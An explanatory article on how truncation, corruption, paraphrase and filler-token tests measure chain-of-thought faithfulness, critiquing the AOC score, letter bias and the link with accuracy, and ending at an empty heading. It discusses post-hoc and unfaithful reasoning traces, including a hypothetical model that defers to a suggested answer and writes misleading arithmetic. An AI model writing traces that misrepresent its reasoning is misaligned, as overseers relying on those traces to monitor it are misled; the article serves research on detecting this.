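# Confounds in Chain-of-Thought Intervention Tests: Accuracy, Edited Traces and the Limits of Text Dependence

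## How do truncation and corruption tests score a chain of thought?

A large language model often answers questions better if it first writes out intermediate steps. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, and a trace is the chain a model writes for one question. In 2023 the usual way to get a trace was to add a phrase like "let's think step by step" to the prompt. Since then developers have trained reasoning models that write long traces before they answer.

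A trace reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and people want to use it as one. A doctor or lawyer may want to check the reasons behind a recommendation, and safety researchers hope to catch a model planning something harmful by reading its trace. Both uses assume that the trace is accurate, but nothing about the way models produce text guarantees that. A model could settle on an answer early in its computation and then write a plausible argument for it.

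Researchers can test a chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting an error or replacing it with something else, then checking whether the model's answer changes. These experiments are easy to run, but it is much harder to say what a changed or unchanged answer shows about the model's reasoning.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The accuracy of such a record is usually called faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They were writing about language-processing systems in general, before chain-of-thought prompting caught on, and they spend much of the paper warning against confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without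 being faithful. For example, an engineer could train a separate component to write explanations by imitating human-written ones. Its explanations would sound right, but they might not describe what the model did.

In their example of the danger, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge would rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

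Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that wouldn't need the explanation. They say an evaluation shouldn't rely on correct answers either, since a good method must also explain a model's errors. They think a yes-or-no verdict is unworkable, because every explanation simplifies and a critic can always find a counterexample. They ask for degrees of faithfulness instead.

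### Four tests on one question

If reading a chain of thought isn't enough to judge it, the evidence has to come from the model's behaviour. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces four tests of this kind. Its running example is a word problem about an invented people, the Huhulians. Thirty per cent of Huhulians own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to work out what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four, choosing from 0.084% (A), 24% (B), 4.67% (C), 7.2% (D) and 15.6% (E).

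The model's trace has four sentences. It restates the 30%, restates the 24%, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%, and names D. A further prompt asks for the single most likely answer, and the model gives D.

In the early answering test, experimenters truncate this trace after a given sentence and ask the model to answer without further reasoning. They repeat this at every sentence boundary, starting from an empty trace. If the model already picks D after reading only that 30% of Huhulians own a television, it didn't need the written multiplication to get there, and the result counts against faithfulness. The test looks for post-hoc reasoning, which the model writes after it has already reached its answer internally.

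Adding mistakes is another way to test whether the model ignores its written reasoning. The experimenters corrupt one sentence, discard everything after it and let the model rewrite the rest of the trace before it answers. In the Huhulian trace, they change 24% to 20%. The model then takes 20% of 30%, gets 6%, finds no such option and picks C, 4.67%. The answer changed, so the model was evidently not ignoring the text. An unchanged answer would have counted against faithfulness.

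A language model also writes the mistakes, in this case a pretrained model that hasn't been further trained to act as an assistant. It is given the question, one sentence of reasoning and a few examples of how to add a mistake. One example changes pro bono work from voluntary to legally required. Lanham and colleagues judged that the model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may have contained no real error for the model being tested to follow.

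The Huhulian case also exposes a weakness in the scoring. The paper reports that when a model's reasoning leads to a number missing from the options, the model often picks the closest one, and it gives this trace as an example. But 7.2 is closer to 6 than 4.67 is. Had the model picked the closest option, it would have answered D again, and the test would have scored the trace as ignored even though the model had followed it step by step.

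Paraphrasing tests whether the wording of a trace carries information that the model could use and a human reader would miss. A language model rewords the opening sentences without access to the question, so that the rewording isn't steered towards the right answer. The original model then writes the remaining sentences and answers. If accuracy fell once "own at least one TV" had become, say, "have a television", the model must have been relying on something other than the stated content, which would count against faithfulness. The experimenters reword the trace from the front, a bit more each time, because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, and a paraphrase of the whole trace would give the model its own conclusion.

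The filler-token test replaces the trace with a row of dots, and the model answers without writing anything. A longer text gives the model more computation before it has to answer, and the benefit of a trace may come from that extra computation rather than from the words. The rows ranged from zero tokens to the length of the longest trace for that question, in steps of five (a token is a word or a piece of one). In this test, a rise in accuracy counts against faithfulness, since it would mean that the model can do useful work that the text doesn't mention.

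In the last two tests, dots did not improve accuracy on any task, and paraphrased traces gave almost the same accuracy as the originals. Accuracy dropped slightly on two tasks with dots, possibly because rows of dots look so unlike the model's training text. Lanham and colleagues concluded that neither extra computation alone nor information hidden in the wording explained why the traces helped. However, *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) cites later work by Pfau and colleagues in which some computation did move into filler tokens.

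### Area over the curve

The early answering and adding mistakes tests each produce a measurement for every point at which the experimenters intervene. To compare tasks, Lanham and colleagues reduce each series of measurements to one number, the area over the curve (AOC).

For early answering, the horizontal axis of the curve is the share of the trace that the model sees, and the vertical axis is the share of traces for which the answer at that point matches the answer after the full trace. If the model reaches its final answer early, the curve starts high and stays there, so the area over the curve (AOC) is small. The AOC is large when the answer keeps changing until the end, so a higher AOC means that the answer depends more on the text.

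Take an invented task on which every trace has four sentences. With no trace at all, the model's answer matches its full-trace answer 60% of the time. After one sentence the figure is 70%, after two 80%, after three 95%, and after all four it is 100% by definition. The trapezoid rule joins these points with straight lines and adds up the area underneath. The four strips have average heights of 65%, 75%, 87.5% and 97.5%, and each is a quarter of the total width, which makes 0.8125. What remains above the curve is 0.1875, so the AOC is about 0.19. In general, if *m*ᵢ is the match rate after *i* of *n* sentences,

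AOC = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ (*m*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ₊₁)/2, with the sum running from *i* = 0 to *n* − 1.

Real traces differ in length, so a task's score is the average of the AOCs for each length, weighted by how common that length is. If 60% of a task's traces had four sentences and an AOC of 0.19, and the other 40% had three sentences and an AOC of 0.10, the task would score about 0.15.

In practice, this number doesn't reach 1. A model that guessed at random among five options until it saw the last of four sentences would still match its final answer a fifth of the time before then, so it would score 0.70 by the trapezoid rule. The number also doesn't show the shape of the curve. A match rate that stayed at about 79% through the first three sentences and then jumped to 100% would give the same 0.19 as the steady climb above, even though the whole rise would come from the last sentence, which usually just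 states the answer.

In the adding-mistakes test, the horizontal axis is the share of the trace that comes before the corrupted sentence, and the AOC summarises the curve in the same way. Unlike in the truncation test, the model rewrites part of the trace after the mistake, with some randomness, so the answer will sometimes change for reasons unrelated to the error. Lanham and colleagues plot how often two independent traces agree by chance in their paraphrasing results, but their AOC does not subtract such a baseline.

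Researchers still use the score, sometimes in altered form. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports early-answering AOCs from 0.284 to 0.580 for the reasoning model Qwen3-14B on four benchmarks. These aren't comparable with the 2023 scores, because the paper's curve plots how often the answer from the truncated trace is correct, while the 2023 curve plots how often it matches the model's own final answer.

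### What the 2023 model did

The main experiments used one model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which Anthropic had trained to be a helpful assistant. The experimenters collected 100 traces from it for each question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The traces were short by present standards, averaging four sentences, and 89% had between three and six.

| Task | Early-answering AOC | Adding-mistakes AOC | Accuracy without a trace (%) | Change in accuracy with a trace (points) |
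|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic, from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | +1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | +2.7 |
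| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | +0.8 |

On AQuA, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the answer often stayed unsettled until the last two sentences. On OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, so the model could have given the same answer without the reasoning for most of those questions. The two tests rank the tasks almost identically, which is some evidence that they measure the same property. Adding mistakes gives a higher score than truncation on all eight tasks, and at least part of that gap may come from the randomness of rewriting the trace.

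Lanham and colleagues were surprised that AOC had so little relation to how much the traces improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest AOC, yet its traces raised accuracy by only one point. This can happen because AOC counts every change of answer equally, whether the trace corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. AOC is much more closely related to accuracy without a trace, and later critics based their argument on that kind of pattern. Lanham and colleagues also noticed it on AQuA and LogiQA, and suggested that a model relies on its written steps when it can't do the task without them.

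These results come from a model that is now more than three years old. Newer traces run to hundreds of tokens or more, and the same kind of test gives different results on them. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, truncated traces from three recent reasoning models, keeping only questions on which the trace made a real difference. The answer typically settled closer to the middle of the trace than to its end, often within a single sentence.

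### Model size and the same-answer rate

The low text dependence on some tasks raised the question of whether a model of a different size would show more. Early answering requires a new answer at every sentence boundary of every trace, and adding mistakes requires a new error and a new continuation each time. Repeating both tests for a whole series of models would have taken a lot of compute, so Lanham and colleagues kept only the leftmost point of the early-answering curve, where the model sees no trace. This point gives the same-answer rate, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. It is 60% in the invented example above.

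They justified using this one number on the grounds that it predicts the full results well, including the order of the tasks in the table. This is a reasonable but limited check, because the table covers eight tasks on one model, while the shortcut is used to compare many models on one task. A measure can rank tasks correctly and still mislead about the effect of model size if something other than reliance on the text changes as models grow. They didn't run the fuller tests across model sizes, so they couldn't check for this directly.

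The hypothesis was that larger models would look less faithful, since a model that can already work out the answer has less use for written steps. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model did change its answer more often than the 175-billion one. But on every task except AQuA and LogiQA, the 13-billion model looked the most faithful of the whole series, so text dependence rose up to a middling model size and then fell. The suggested explanation for the rise was that the smallest models couldn't yet use a chain of thought, and models below 13 billion parameters did gain little or no accuracy from one.

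The next experiment used addition problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers to control difficulty directly. The model wrote out its answer instead of choosing from options. The same-answer rate rose with model size on every version of the task, and at a given size it was higher on the easier sums. The paper therefore suggests that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model than the best one available, especially for easy tasks.

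The finding that bigger models are less faithful became the study's best-known result. It is based entirely on the same-answer rate and comes from one family of models from 2023. Xin has since found the opposite trend on a puzzle that models can't solve without writing out the steps.

### From a changed answer to faithfulness

These scores bear on faithfulness because if a model gives the same answer whatever happens to its trace, the trace didn't produce the answer. In that case, as Lanham and colleagues put it, there is no strong reason to believe that the trace is faithful. If the answer does change, the model was using the text, which rules out at least one way of being unfaithful. They call this approach defence in depth, meaning that each test is supposed to rule out a single kind of failure and none is supposed to prove that a trace is faithful.

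Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) move more directly from a changed answer to a faithful trace in a companion paper, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. They used truncation and corruption to compare ways of prompting a model. A planted mistake changed the answer on 9.6% of questions when the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought, and on 33.6% when it had to split the question into subquestions and answer each one separately, without seeing the others. They concluded that the second method gives more faithful reasoning, because text that plays a causal role in the answer is more likely to reflect how the model reasons. That may be so, but they are treating a measure of whether the model uses the text as a measure of whether the text accurately describes its reasoning.

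In 2023, Lanham and colleagues interpreted their scores more carefully than many who later used them. They wrote that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful and that reasoning can be unfaithful without being post-hoc. They granted that their list of possible failures might be incomplete and that models trained in other ways might behave differently. The biggest limitation they named was the lack of ground truth about how the model reasoned. Without it, they couldn't check any trace against the model's actual reasoning or say how much weight each test deserved.

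Truncation and corruption tests directly measure text dependence, the degree to which the final answer changes when someone removes or alters the trace. Faithfulness is how accurately the trace represents the process behind the answer. The Huhulian question shows how a trace can have one without the other. A strong model might multiply 0.24 by 0.3 internally before it writes a word, and then write out that same multiplication. Deleting the text would not change the answer, but the text would still be a fair account of what the model did. Now suppose the prompt had included the remark "I think the answer is B", and the model had gone along with it and written bad arithmetic that ended at 24%. Without that arithmetic the model might well have answered D, so the test would show text dependence, but the trace would be unfaithful because it didn't mention the remark.

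## How were the scores found to track answer-letter habits and accuracy?

The claim that larger models are less faithful came from a single family of models that Anthropic had not released, so outsiders couldn't check it directly. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the size experiments on publicly available models. They asked whether text dependence also falls with size in other families, whether the fall starts at 13 billion parameters, as Lanham and colleagues had found, and whether it starts at a smaller size on easier tasks.

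The same fall appeared in the most capable family tested. But small models could get a high same-answer rate just by picking the same letter every time. After a correction for this habit, the rate closely followed accuracy. A score meant to measure faithfulness may therefore be mostly disguised accuracy, a measure of how often the model is right.

### Three families of public models

The closest match to Anthropic's models was the chat version of Meta's Llama 2, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Google's FLAN-T5 came in five sizes from 77 million to 11.3 billion parameters, and the experimenters added its 20-billion-parameter relative, FLAN-UL2. Google had trained these models to follow instructions on more than 1,800 language tasks. Pythia DPO had the smallest models, in six sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Other researchers had fine-tuned them on data about which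 answers people prefer.

Bentham and colleagues used the same eight multiple-choice benchmarks, prompts and sampling settings as the original study. They also wrote their own addition problems, 2,000 for each combination of number length (two or three digits) and how many numbers were added. They left out the early-answering and adding-mistakes tests, so their results bear directly only on the same-answer rate. They published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which gave it a reproducibility certification.

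### Which scaling trends came back

Llama 2 showed the reported fall in text dependence. Averaged over the eight benchmarks in the paper's tables, the same-answer rate was 58% for the 7-billion model, 60% for the 13-billion one and 65% for the 70-billion one. The largest model had the highest rate on every benchmark except AQuA and MMLU, where a trace improved its accuracy most, by 10 and 12 points. One would expect this from a measure of reliance on the text. TruthfulQA fits this expectation less well, because the trace helped the largest model almost as much there, but its same-answer rate was still the highest of the three.

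Bentham and colleagues did not reproduce the turning point at 13 billion parameters. Text dependence was already falling between the 7-billion and 13-billion Llama models, so any peak must lie below 7 billion. For Pythia DPO, they describe a V shape like the one in the original study, with the same-answer rate lowest at 1 billion parameters. The first version of their paper, posted in February 2024, fits that description, with the average rate rising from 20% at 1 billion parameters to 28% at 1.4 billion and 30% at 2.8 billion. The final version has new numbers for many of these models, and the averages at those sizes fall from 36% to 32% and then 29%, so the published tables for the main experiment no longer show the right-hand side of the V.

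FLAN-T5 alone showed no trend in the same-answer rate. The rate rose when FLAN-UL2 was added, but that rise depends on a single model that was trained differently.

Bentham and colleagues could report only Llama 2 results on the addition problems because they couldn't reliably extract answers from the smaller models. Lanham and colleagues had seen the same-answer rate rise steadily with model size, but in Llama 2 the 13-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate on both two-digit and three-digit problems. The most faithful size by this measure therefore didn't depend on difficulty, though Bentham and colleagues warn that three sizes may be too few to see a shift.

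### Letter bias

The left side of the original V was harder to explain than the right, because the smallest models could hardly do the tasks but often gave the same answer with and without a trace. The replication found a reason in its own small models, which showed letter bias, the habit of choosing the same option letter regardless of the options' content.

In their presentation slides, Bentham and colleagues illustrate the answer-letter habit with a question about Huhulians and their televisions. A model picks D, the correct answer of 7.2%. The experimenters then reorder the options so that 7.2% is under E and 4.67% is under D. The model picks D again, which means its answer has changed to 4.67%. If they had kept the original order and only added a reasoning trace, the second D would have counted as a sign that the model didn't need its reasoning.

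A model's habit of choosing a particular answer letter can strongly affect its accuracy on TruthfulQA, because the correct option is always A in the version the experimenters used. With the options in that order and without a chain-of-thought trace, the 70-million-parameter Pythia model answered every question correctly, while the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 0.8%. When the experimenters shuffled the options, the models scored 26% and 24% respectively, roughly what guessing would give.

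To measure the effect on the same-answer rate, they compared two conditions. In one, the model saw the same order of options with and without a trace. In the other, it saw two different orders, and a match meant choosing the same option text. These are the results on ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options:

| Model | Accuracy with a trace (%) | Same-answer rate, same order (%) | Same-answer rate, different orders (%) |
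|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 24.8 | 99.8 | 23.0 |
| Pythia DPO 160M | 25.4 | 99.4 | 22.8 |
| Pythia DPO 410M | 25.4 | 84.0 | 24.6 |
| Pythia DPO 1B | 25.4 | 38.2 | 22.8 |
| Pythia DPO 1.4B | 22.1 | 32.4 | 25.0 |
| Pythia DPO 2.8B | 25.4 | 32.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.1 | 65.1 | 52.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.1 | 68.6 | 62.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 74.7 | 76.8 | 75.2 |

All six Pythia models perform at about chance. But when the options stay in the same order, their same-answer rates range from 99.8% down to 32.2%, which under the original interpretation would mean that larger Pythia models are much more faithful than smaller ones. When the order changes, the 70-million-parameter model's rate drops from 99.8% to 23.0%, and the differences between the six models almost disappear. Those differences came from how strongly models of each size favored particular answer letters. The largest Llama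 model's rate barely changes, from 76.8% to 75.2%, because it mostly chooses options by their content.

This doesn't prove that letter bias produced the left side of the original V. Lanham and colleagues didn't say how they ordered the options, and their small models may not have had this bias. Bentham and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test those models. They did show that something unrelated to reasoning can give a weak model a high same-answer rate, and that the rate alone isn't enough to tell when this has happened.

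### The normalised score

The main results in the final paper use a different correction. The experimenters ask the model each question twice without a trace, shuffling the options in between, and count how often it repeats its letter. They then divide the same-answer rate by this figure:

normalised score = (same-answer rate) / (letter-repeat rate after shuffling).

A higher score, like a higher same-answer rate, is supposed to mean less faithful reasoning. A model that always picks D gives the same answer 100% of the time and repeats its letter 100% of the time, so it scores 1. A model that guesses at random among four options does each 25% of the time, so it also scores 1. Every model that ignores the content of the options therefore scores about 1, however strong its letter habit.

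A model that answers every question correctly also gives the same answer 100% of the time. But shuffling leaves the correct option under the same letter only a quarter of the time, so the model picks the same letter only that often, and its normalised score is 1/0.25, or 4. On four-option questions, the score therefore runs from about 1 for models that pick letters regardless of the options to 4 for models that answer every question correctly, so it isn't a percentage.

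After normalisation, Pythia's high scores at small sizes fell and the V became much shallower. Llama 2 still looked less faithful as it grew.

### The correlation with accuracy

Bentham and colleagues then plotted the scores against accuracy with a trace, using one point for each model on each benchmark, and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

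Accuracy explained almost none of the variation in the ordinary same-answer rate (R² = 0.025). For the normalised score, R² was 0.740. It was 0.862 for the unnormalised rate when the model saw the options in different orders with and without a trace. In both corrected versions, models that answered more questions correctly looked less faithful.

They argue that such a close fit makes the score too simple a measure of faithfulness. Taken at face value, the score would tend to count any improvement in a model's accuracy as a loss of honesty, and they reject the idea that a more accurate model is automatically less faithful. They advise against using the rate of changed answers to assess faithfulness. They also suggest that larger models may hold the content of the written steps in their parameters and use it without writing it down. The slides raise the question of whether large models really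 are less faithful or current methods just fail to detect their faithfulness. The correlation would appear in either case, so it can't settle the question.

### What the division does to the result

The jump from 0.025 to 0.740 needs a closer look, because the normalised score has a link with accuracy built into it. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *q* of the questions and follows it wherever it moves. With *k* options, a random shuffle leaves that answer under the same letter 1/*k* of the time. On the remaining questions, suppose the model repeats its letter at a rate *b*. The denominator is then

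*N* = *q*/*k* + (1 − *q*) × *b*.

If a model always repeats its letter on questions it can't solve, *b* is 1. With four options, *N* is then 1 if the model can solve none of the questions, 0.625 if it can solve half and 0.25 if it can solve all of them. A same-answer rate of 75% would give normalised scores of 0.75, 1.2 and 3. The normalised score would rise with accuracy even though the same-answer rate, which is supposed to measure faithfulness, hadn't changed.

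The paper's own plots of the denominator are consistent with this. Larger models repeat the same letter less often and the same answer text more often.

The effect on ARC-Challenge is large. The 70-million-parameter Pythia model must have a denominator close to 1, so its normalised score is about 1. The largest Llama model answers 78% of the questions correctly without a reasoning trace. By the formula above, its denominator should lie between 0.25, if it has no letter habit, and 0.41, if it falls back on one letter whenever it doesn't know the answer. Its normalised score is then between 1.9 and 3.1. Pythia looked less faithful than Llama before the division (99.8% against 76.8%), and the division alone reverses that order.

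The increase in the correlation from 0.025 to 0.740 comes entirely from the division, because nothing else in the score changes. Part of the increase is the intended correction, since the ordinary correlation was so low mainly because of weak models with strong letter habits. The rest comes from inflating the scores of capable models. The paper plots the denominators but doesn't tabulate them, so its tables don't allow a precise split. In principle, the inflation could account for much of the 0.740, so that figure is weak evidence on its own.

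The result of 0.862 is better evidence. With the options in different orders, the experimenters check whether the model chose the same option text both times. A model that always picks D chooses unrelated options, which match about as often as chance predicts, so the reordering removes letter bias without any division. The link with accuracy was slightly stronger here, whereas it should have vanished if the division had created it.

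The Llama 2 results in the tables also support this. Llama has much less letter bias than the small Pythia models, so its same-answer rate needs less correction. Across its 24 points (three sizes on eight benchmarks), the ordinary rate with the options in the same order already has an R² of about 0.86 with accuracy. With different orders, the R² is about 0.87.

The different-orders method has its own weakness. If the answer changes, the cause might be the trace or the new order. It was the main method in the first version of the paper, where it gave an R² of 0.912. Bentham and colleagues thank their reviewers for helping them remove a possible confound, and the final version moves the method to an appendix and uses the normalised score instead, which they think is easier to interpret. For checking the correlation, though, the appendix result is more convincing.

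### Tasks, sizes and errors in the tables

A correlation across models and benchmarks mixes differences between benchmarks with differences between models. Easy benchmarks have high accuracy and high same-answer rates, and so do large models. In the Llama 2 data, most of the variation in accuracy is between benchmarks. Subtracting each benchmark's average leaves only the differences between the three model sizes, and the R² for the ordinary same-answer rate then drops from 0.86 to about 0.48. The study therefore shows quite clearly that the rate tracks how easy a task is for a model, but it is weaker evidence about what happens as a model grows, which is the question it was designed to answer.

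Llama 2 is the only model family that does clearly better than guessing and has results for more than one size. FLAN-T5 should have been a second case, but its numbers appear to contain errors. In the appendix table for the original order of options, the ARC-Challenge rows for the 77-million- and 11.3-billion-parameter models are identical to two decimal places. Both list accuracies of 25.85% and 26.28% and a same-answer rate of 64.42%. On ARC-Easy, three sizes have identical numbers.

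The tables for the shuffled options have a similar problem. The 11.3-billion-parameter model gets 91% on HellaSwag without a reasoning trace but only 29% on ARC-Easy, where a model about a fiftieth of its size gets 54%. Its accuracy on OpenBookQA falls from 74% to 26% after the shuffle, and the other four FLAN-T5 sizes end up with almost the same figures. It looks as though someone recorded a small model's results under several names, or scored some answers against the wrong key. Either mistake could hide a trend, so the lack of one in FLAN-T5 is only weak evidence that none exists.

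The Pythia results also have a smaller oddity. With the answer choices in different orders on OpenBookQA, the 70-million-parameter model has accuracies of exactly 30% and 40% and a same-answer rate of exactly 10%. The table lists 500 questions for this row, but the figures look more like results from ten. None of these problems affects the Llama 2 correlations.

### Newer models and newer scores

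All of these models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, and none was trained to write long reasoning before answering. Later studies suggest that the trend in Llama 2 wasn't unique to it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) examined several sizes of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU questions. It used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, so it didn't depend on comparing an answer with and without a trace. Probes predicted the final answer more accurately at the start of the reasoning in larger models, although the results for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions were similar.

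*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) ran a corruption test on two-digit multiplication, changing one intermediate product in the trace. The final answer followed the change 66.3% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 45.6% in the 14-billion-parameter one. Letter bias can't explain this, because the model writes out a number rather than choosing a letter. The paper doesn't claim a general trend from two sizes on one task, and Xin found the opposite on a puzzle.

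Scores were also linked to correctness in a different kind of test. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests whether automatic scores can recover the labels in a benchmark where people marked individual traces as faithful or unfaithful. One of the scores measures how much the answer depends on each step by removing it. The annotators had mostly applied the label "unfaithful" to traces that ended in a wrong answer, so a score could do well largely by predicting which answers were wrong. The link runs in the opposite direction from the one in the replication, because here incorrect answers count as unfaithful. Tracking correctness could therefore make a score look good on this benchmark, although it makes the score look bad in the replication.

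Researchers also still use the uncorrected rate. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) counts a reasoning path as faithful whenever the reasoning changed the answer. The paper warns that this tests whether the reasoning was necessary, that asking for only the answer may change how the model responds, and that some results may vary from run to run. Its list of limitations doesn't mention letter bias or accuracy.

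## Is the link with accuracy an artefact or a real fall in reliance on the text?

Part of the link between accuracy and the same-answer rate is arithmetic. A multiple-choice question has one correct option, so a model that is usually right both with and without a trace will usually give the same answer both times. This holds even if the model reaches the two answers in completely different ways.

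However, a model that is usually right without a trace also has less need for one. The correlation that Bentham and colleagues found could therefore come from a flaw in the score, a real fall in how much capable models rely on their written reasoning, or both.

### How accuracy limits the same-answer rate

Suppose a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly without a trace and a share *b* correctly with one. The same-answer rate *s* can't be lower than *a* + *b* − 1. For example, if the model gets 10% of the questions wrong without a trace and a completely different 10% wrong with one, it is right both times on the other 80%, so those answers match. If the two sets of errors overlap, that share is above 80%.

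There is also an upper limit. If a trace raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, at least 15% of the answers must have changed, so at most 85% can be the same. Together, the limits are

*a* + *b* − 1 ≤ *s* ≤ 1 − |*a* − *b*|,

with zero as the lower limit when *a* + *b* is less than 1.

For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, accuracy limited the possible same-answer rate much more on ARC-Easy than on AQuA. On ARC-Easy, the model answered 92.35% of 1,098 questions correctly without a trace and 91.80% with one, so its same-answer rate had to be between 84.15% and 99.45%. The actual rate was 91.89%. On AQuA, its accuracy was 25.98% without a trace and 35.43% with one, so the rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 90.55%, and it was 39.37%.

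The model's accuracy on ARC-Easy limited how often its answers could change. However heavily it relied on its trace, its same-answer rate there would have been more than twice the 39.37% rate on AQuA. Low accuracy doesn't restrict the rate in this way, so letter bias could raise it almost to 100% in models that were only guessing.

The upper limit matters most on tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. If accuracy without a trace (*a*) is close to zero, the same-answer rate can't be much higher than 1 − *b*, so it has to fall as accuracy with a trace (*b*) approaches 100%. This is one reason to expect better models to look more text-dependent on a puzzle like Xin's, the reverse of the trend on exam questions. Higher accuracy can raise or lower the score, depending on whether the model improves with a trace, without one or both.

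### Correcting for chance agreement

The limits show what is possible, but not how much agreement to expect. One baseline is the rate that would result if the two answers had nothing to do with each other. The model would then be right both times on a share *ab* of the questions. It would be wrong both times on (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and if its wrong answers were spread evenly over the *k* − 1 wrong options, they would match on one in *k* − 1 of those. The expected rate is

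*e* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*k* − 1).

Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa to measure how far two raters agree beyond chance. The same idea gives a corrected score here:

corrected score = (*s* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

The corrected score is the share of changes expected by chance that didn't happen. It is 0 when the answers match only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always match. On ARC-Easy, with four options, *e* is about 85%. If the answers were unrelated, about 165 of the 1,098 would differ, but only 89 did, so the score is 0.46. On AQuA, with five options and 254 questions, *e* is about 21%. About 200 answers would differ by chance and 154 did, so the score is 0.23.

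Before the correction, the model seems to ignore its trace on ARC-Easy, where 8% of answers changed, and to depend on it heavily on AQuA, where 61% changed. The correction makes this difference much smaller but does not remove it. After it, the model made 54% of the expected changes on ARC-Easy and 77% on AQuA.

The usual version of Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater chooses each category, here each letter. The published tables don't give those frequencies, so the formula above has to assume that wrong answers are spread evenly. If a model favours one letter, chance agreement is higher than *e* and the corrected score is too high.

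On AQuA, most of the agreement beyond chance probably came from the position of the options and little from their content. When Bentham and colleagues changed the order of the options between the two answers, the same-answer rate fell to 24.4%, barely above the 20.6% expected by chance, and the corrected score fell to 0.05. On ARC-Easy, the corrected score fell only to 0.34. But changing the order can itself change an answer, so these lower scores may overstate text dependence.

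### Questions that are hard both times

Another problem with the chance baseline is harder to fix. It assumes that a model's correct answers are spread randomly across the questions, but a question that is easy without a trace is usually easy with one too.

A hypothetical model always answers the same 80% of four-option questions correctly. On the other 20%, it has a 50% chance of being right each time, and its wrong answers are random. Its accuracy is 90% with and without a trace. The formula predicts a same-answer rate of 81.3%, but the real rate would be 86.7%, giving a corrected score of 0.29. This score suggests a moderate link, even though the two answers to each question are connected only by the question's difficulty.

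This can be written as a correction to the baseline. Let *C* be the covariance, across questions, between the model's chance of being right without a trace and its chance of being right with one. *C* is positive when the same questions are easy in both conditions. The expected rate becomes

*e* + *C* × *k*/(*k* − 1).

In the invented example, *C* is 0.04, which adds the missing 5.3 points. *C* would have to be about 0.052 to produce all the excess agreement on ARC-Easy, and the two accuracies allow at most about 0.070. So shared difficulty could plausibly account for much of the 0.46, but the tables give only totals, so they can't show how much.

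A better experiment would measure how often a direct answer matches a trace's answer, and how often the answers from two separate traces for the same question match. If both rates are 92%, there is no sign that removing the trace changes answers more than rerunning the model does. If two traces agree 98% of the time and a direct answer agrees with a trace only 92% of the time, the trace is affecting the answer. The agreement between traces is a baseline that accounts for each question's difficulty and for any wrong option the model tends to choose. Lanham and colleagues collected 100 traces per question, so they had much of the data for this comparison.

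### The same pattern in the 2023 scores

The original study's results are also closely related to accuracy. Across its eight tasks, the early-answering AOC tends to be lower where accuracy without a trace is higher. The rank correlation between them is about −0.92, where −1 would mean that the two measures rank the tasks in exactly opposite orders. For the adding-mistakes AOC, it is about −0.90. The early-answering AOC is much more weakly correlated with how much the trace improves accuracy, at about +0.35.

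The limits on the same-answer rate explain part of this, because they apply at every point where the experimenters cut the trace. If a partial trace never makes the model less accurate than no trace, the same-answer rate can't fall below *a* + *b* − 1 anywhere on the curve, so the AOC can't exceed 2 − *a* − *b*. On ARC Easy, where the 2023 model scored 96% both with and without the trace, this ceiling is 0.08, far below AQuA's AOC of 0.44.

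But the actual scores are well below these ceilings. ARC Easy had an AOC of 0.02, and ARC Challenge had 0.05 against a ceiling of 0.22. Accuracy rules out a high score on easy tasks, but it doesn't force the scores to be this low. The remaining gap could come from shared difficulty, or from the answer really being fixed before the model wrote anything.

### Two explanations of the correlation

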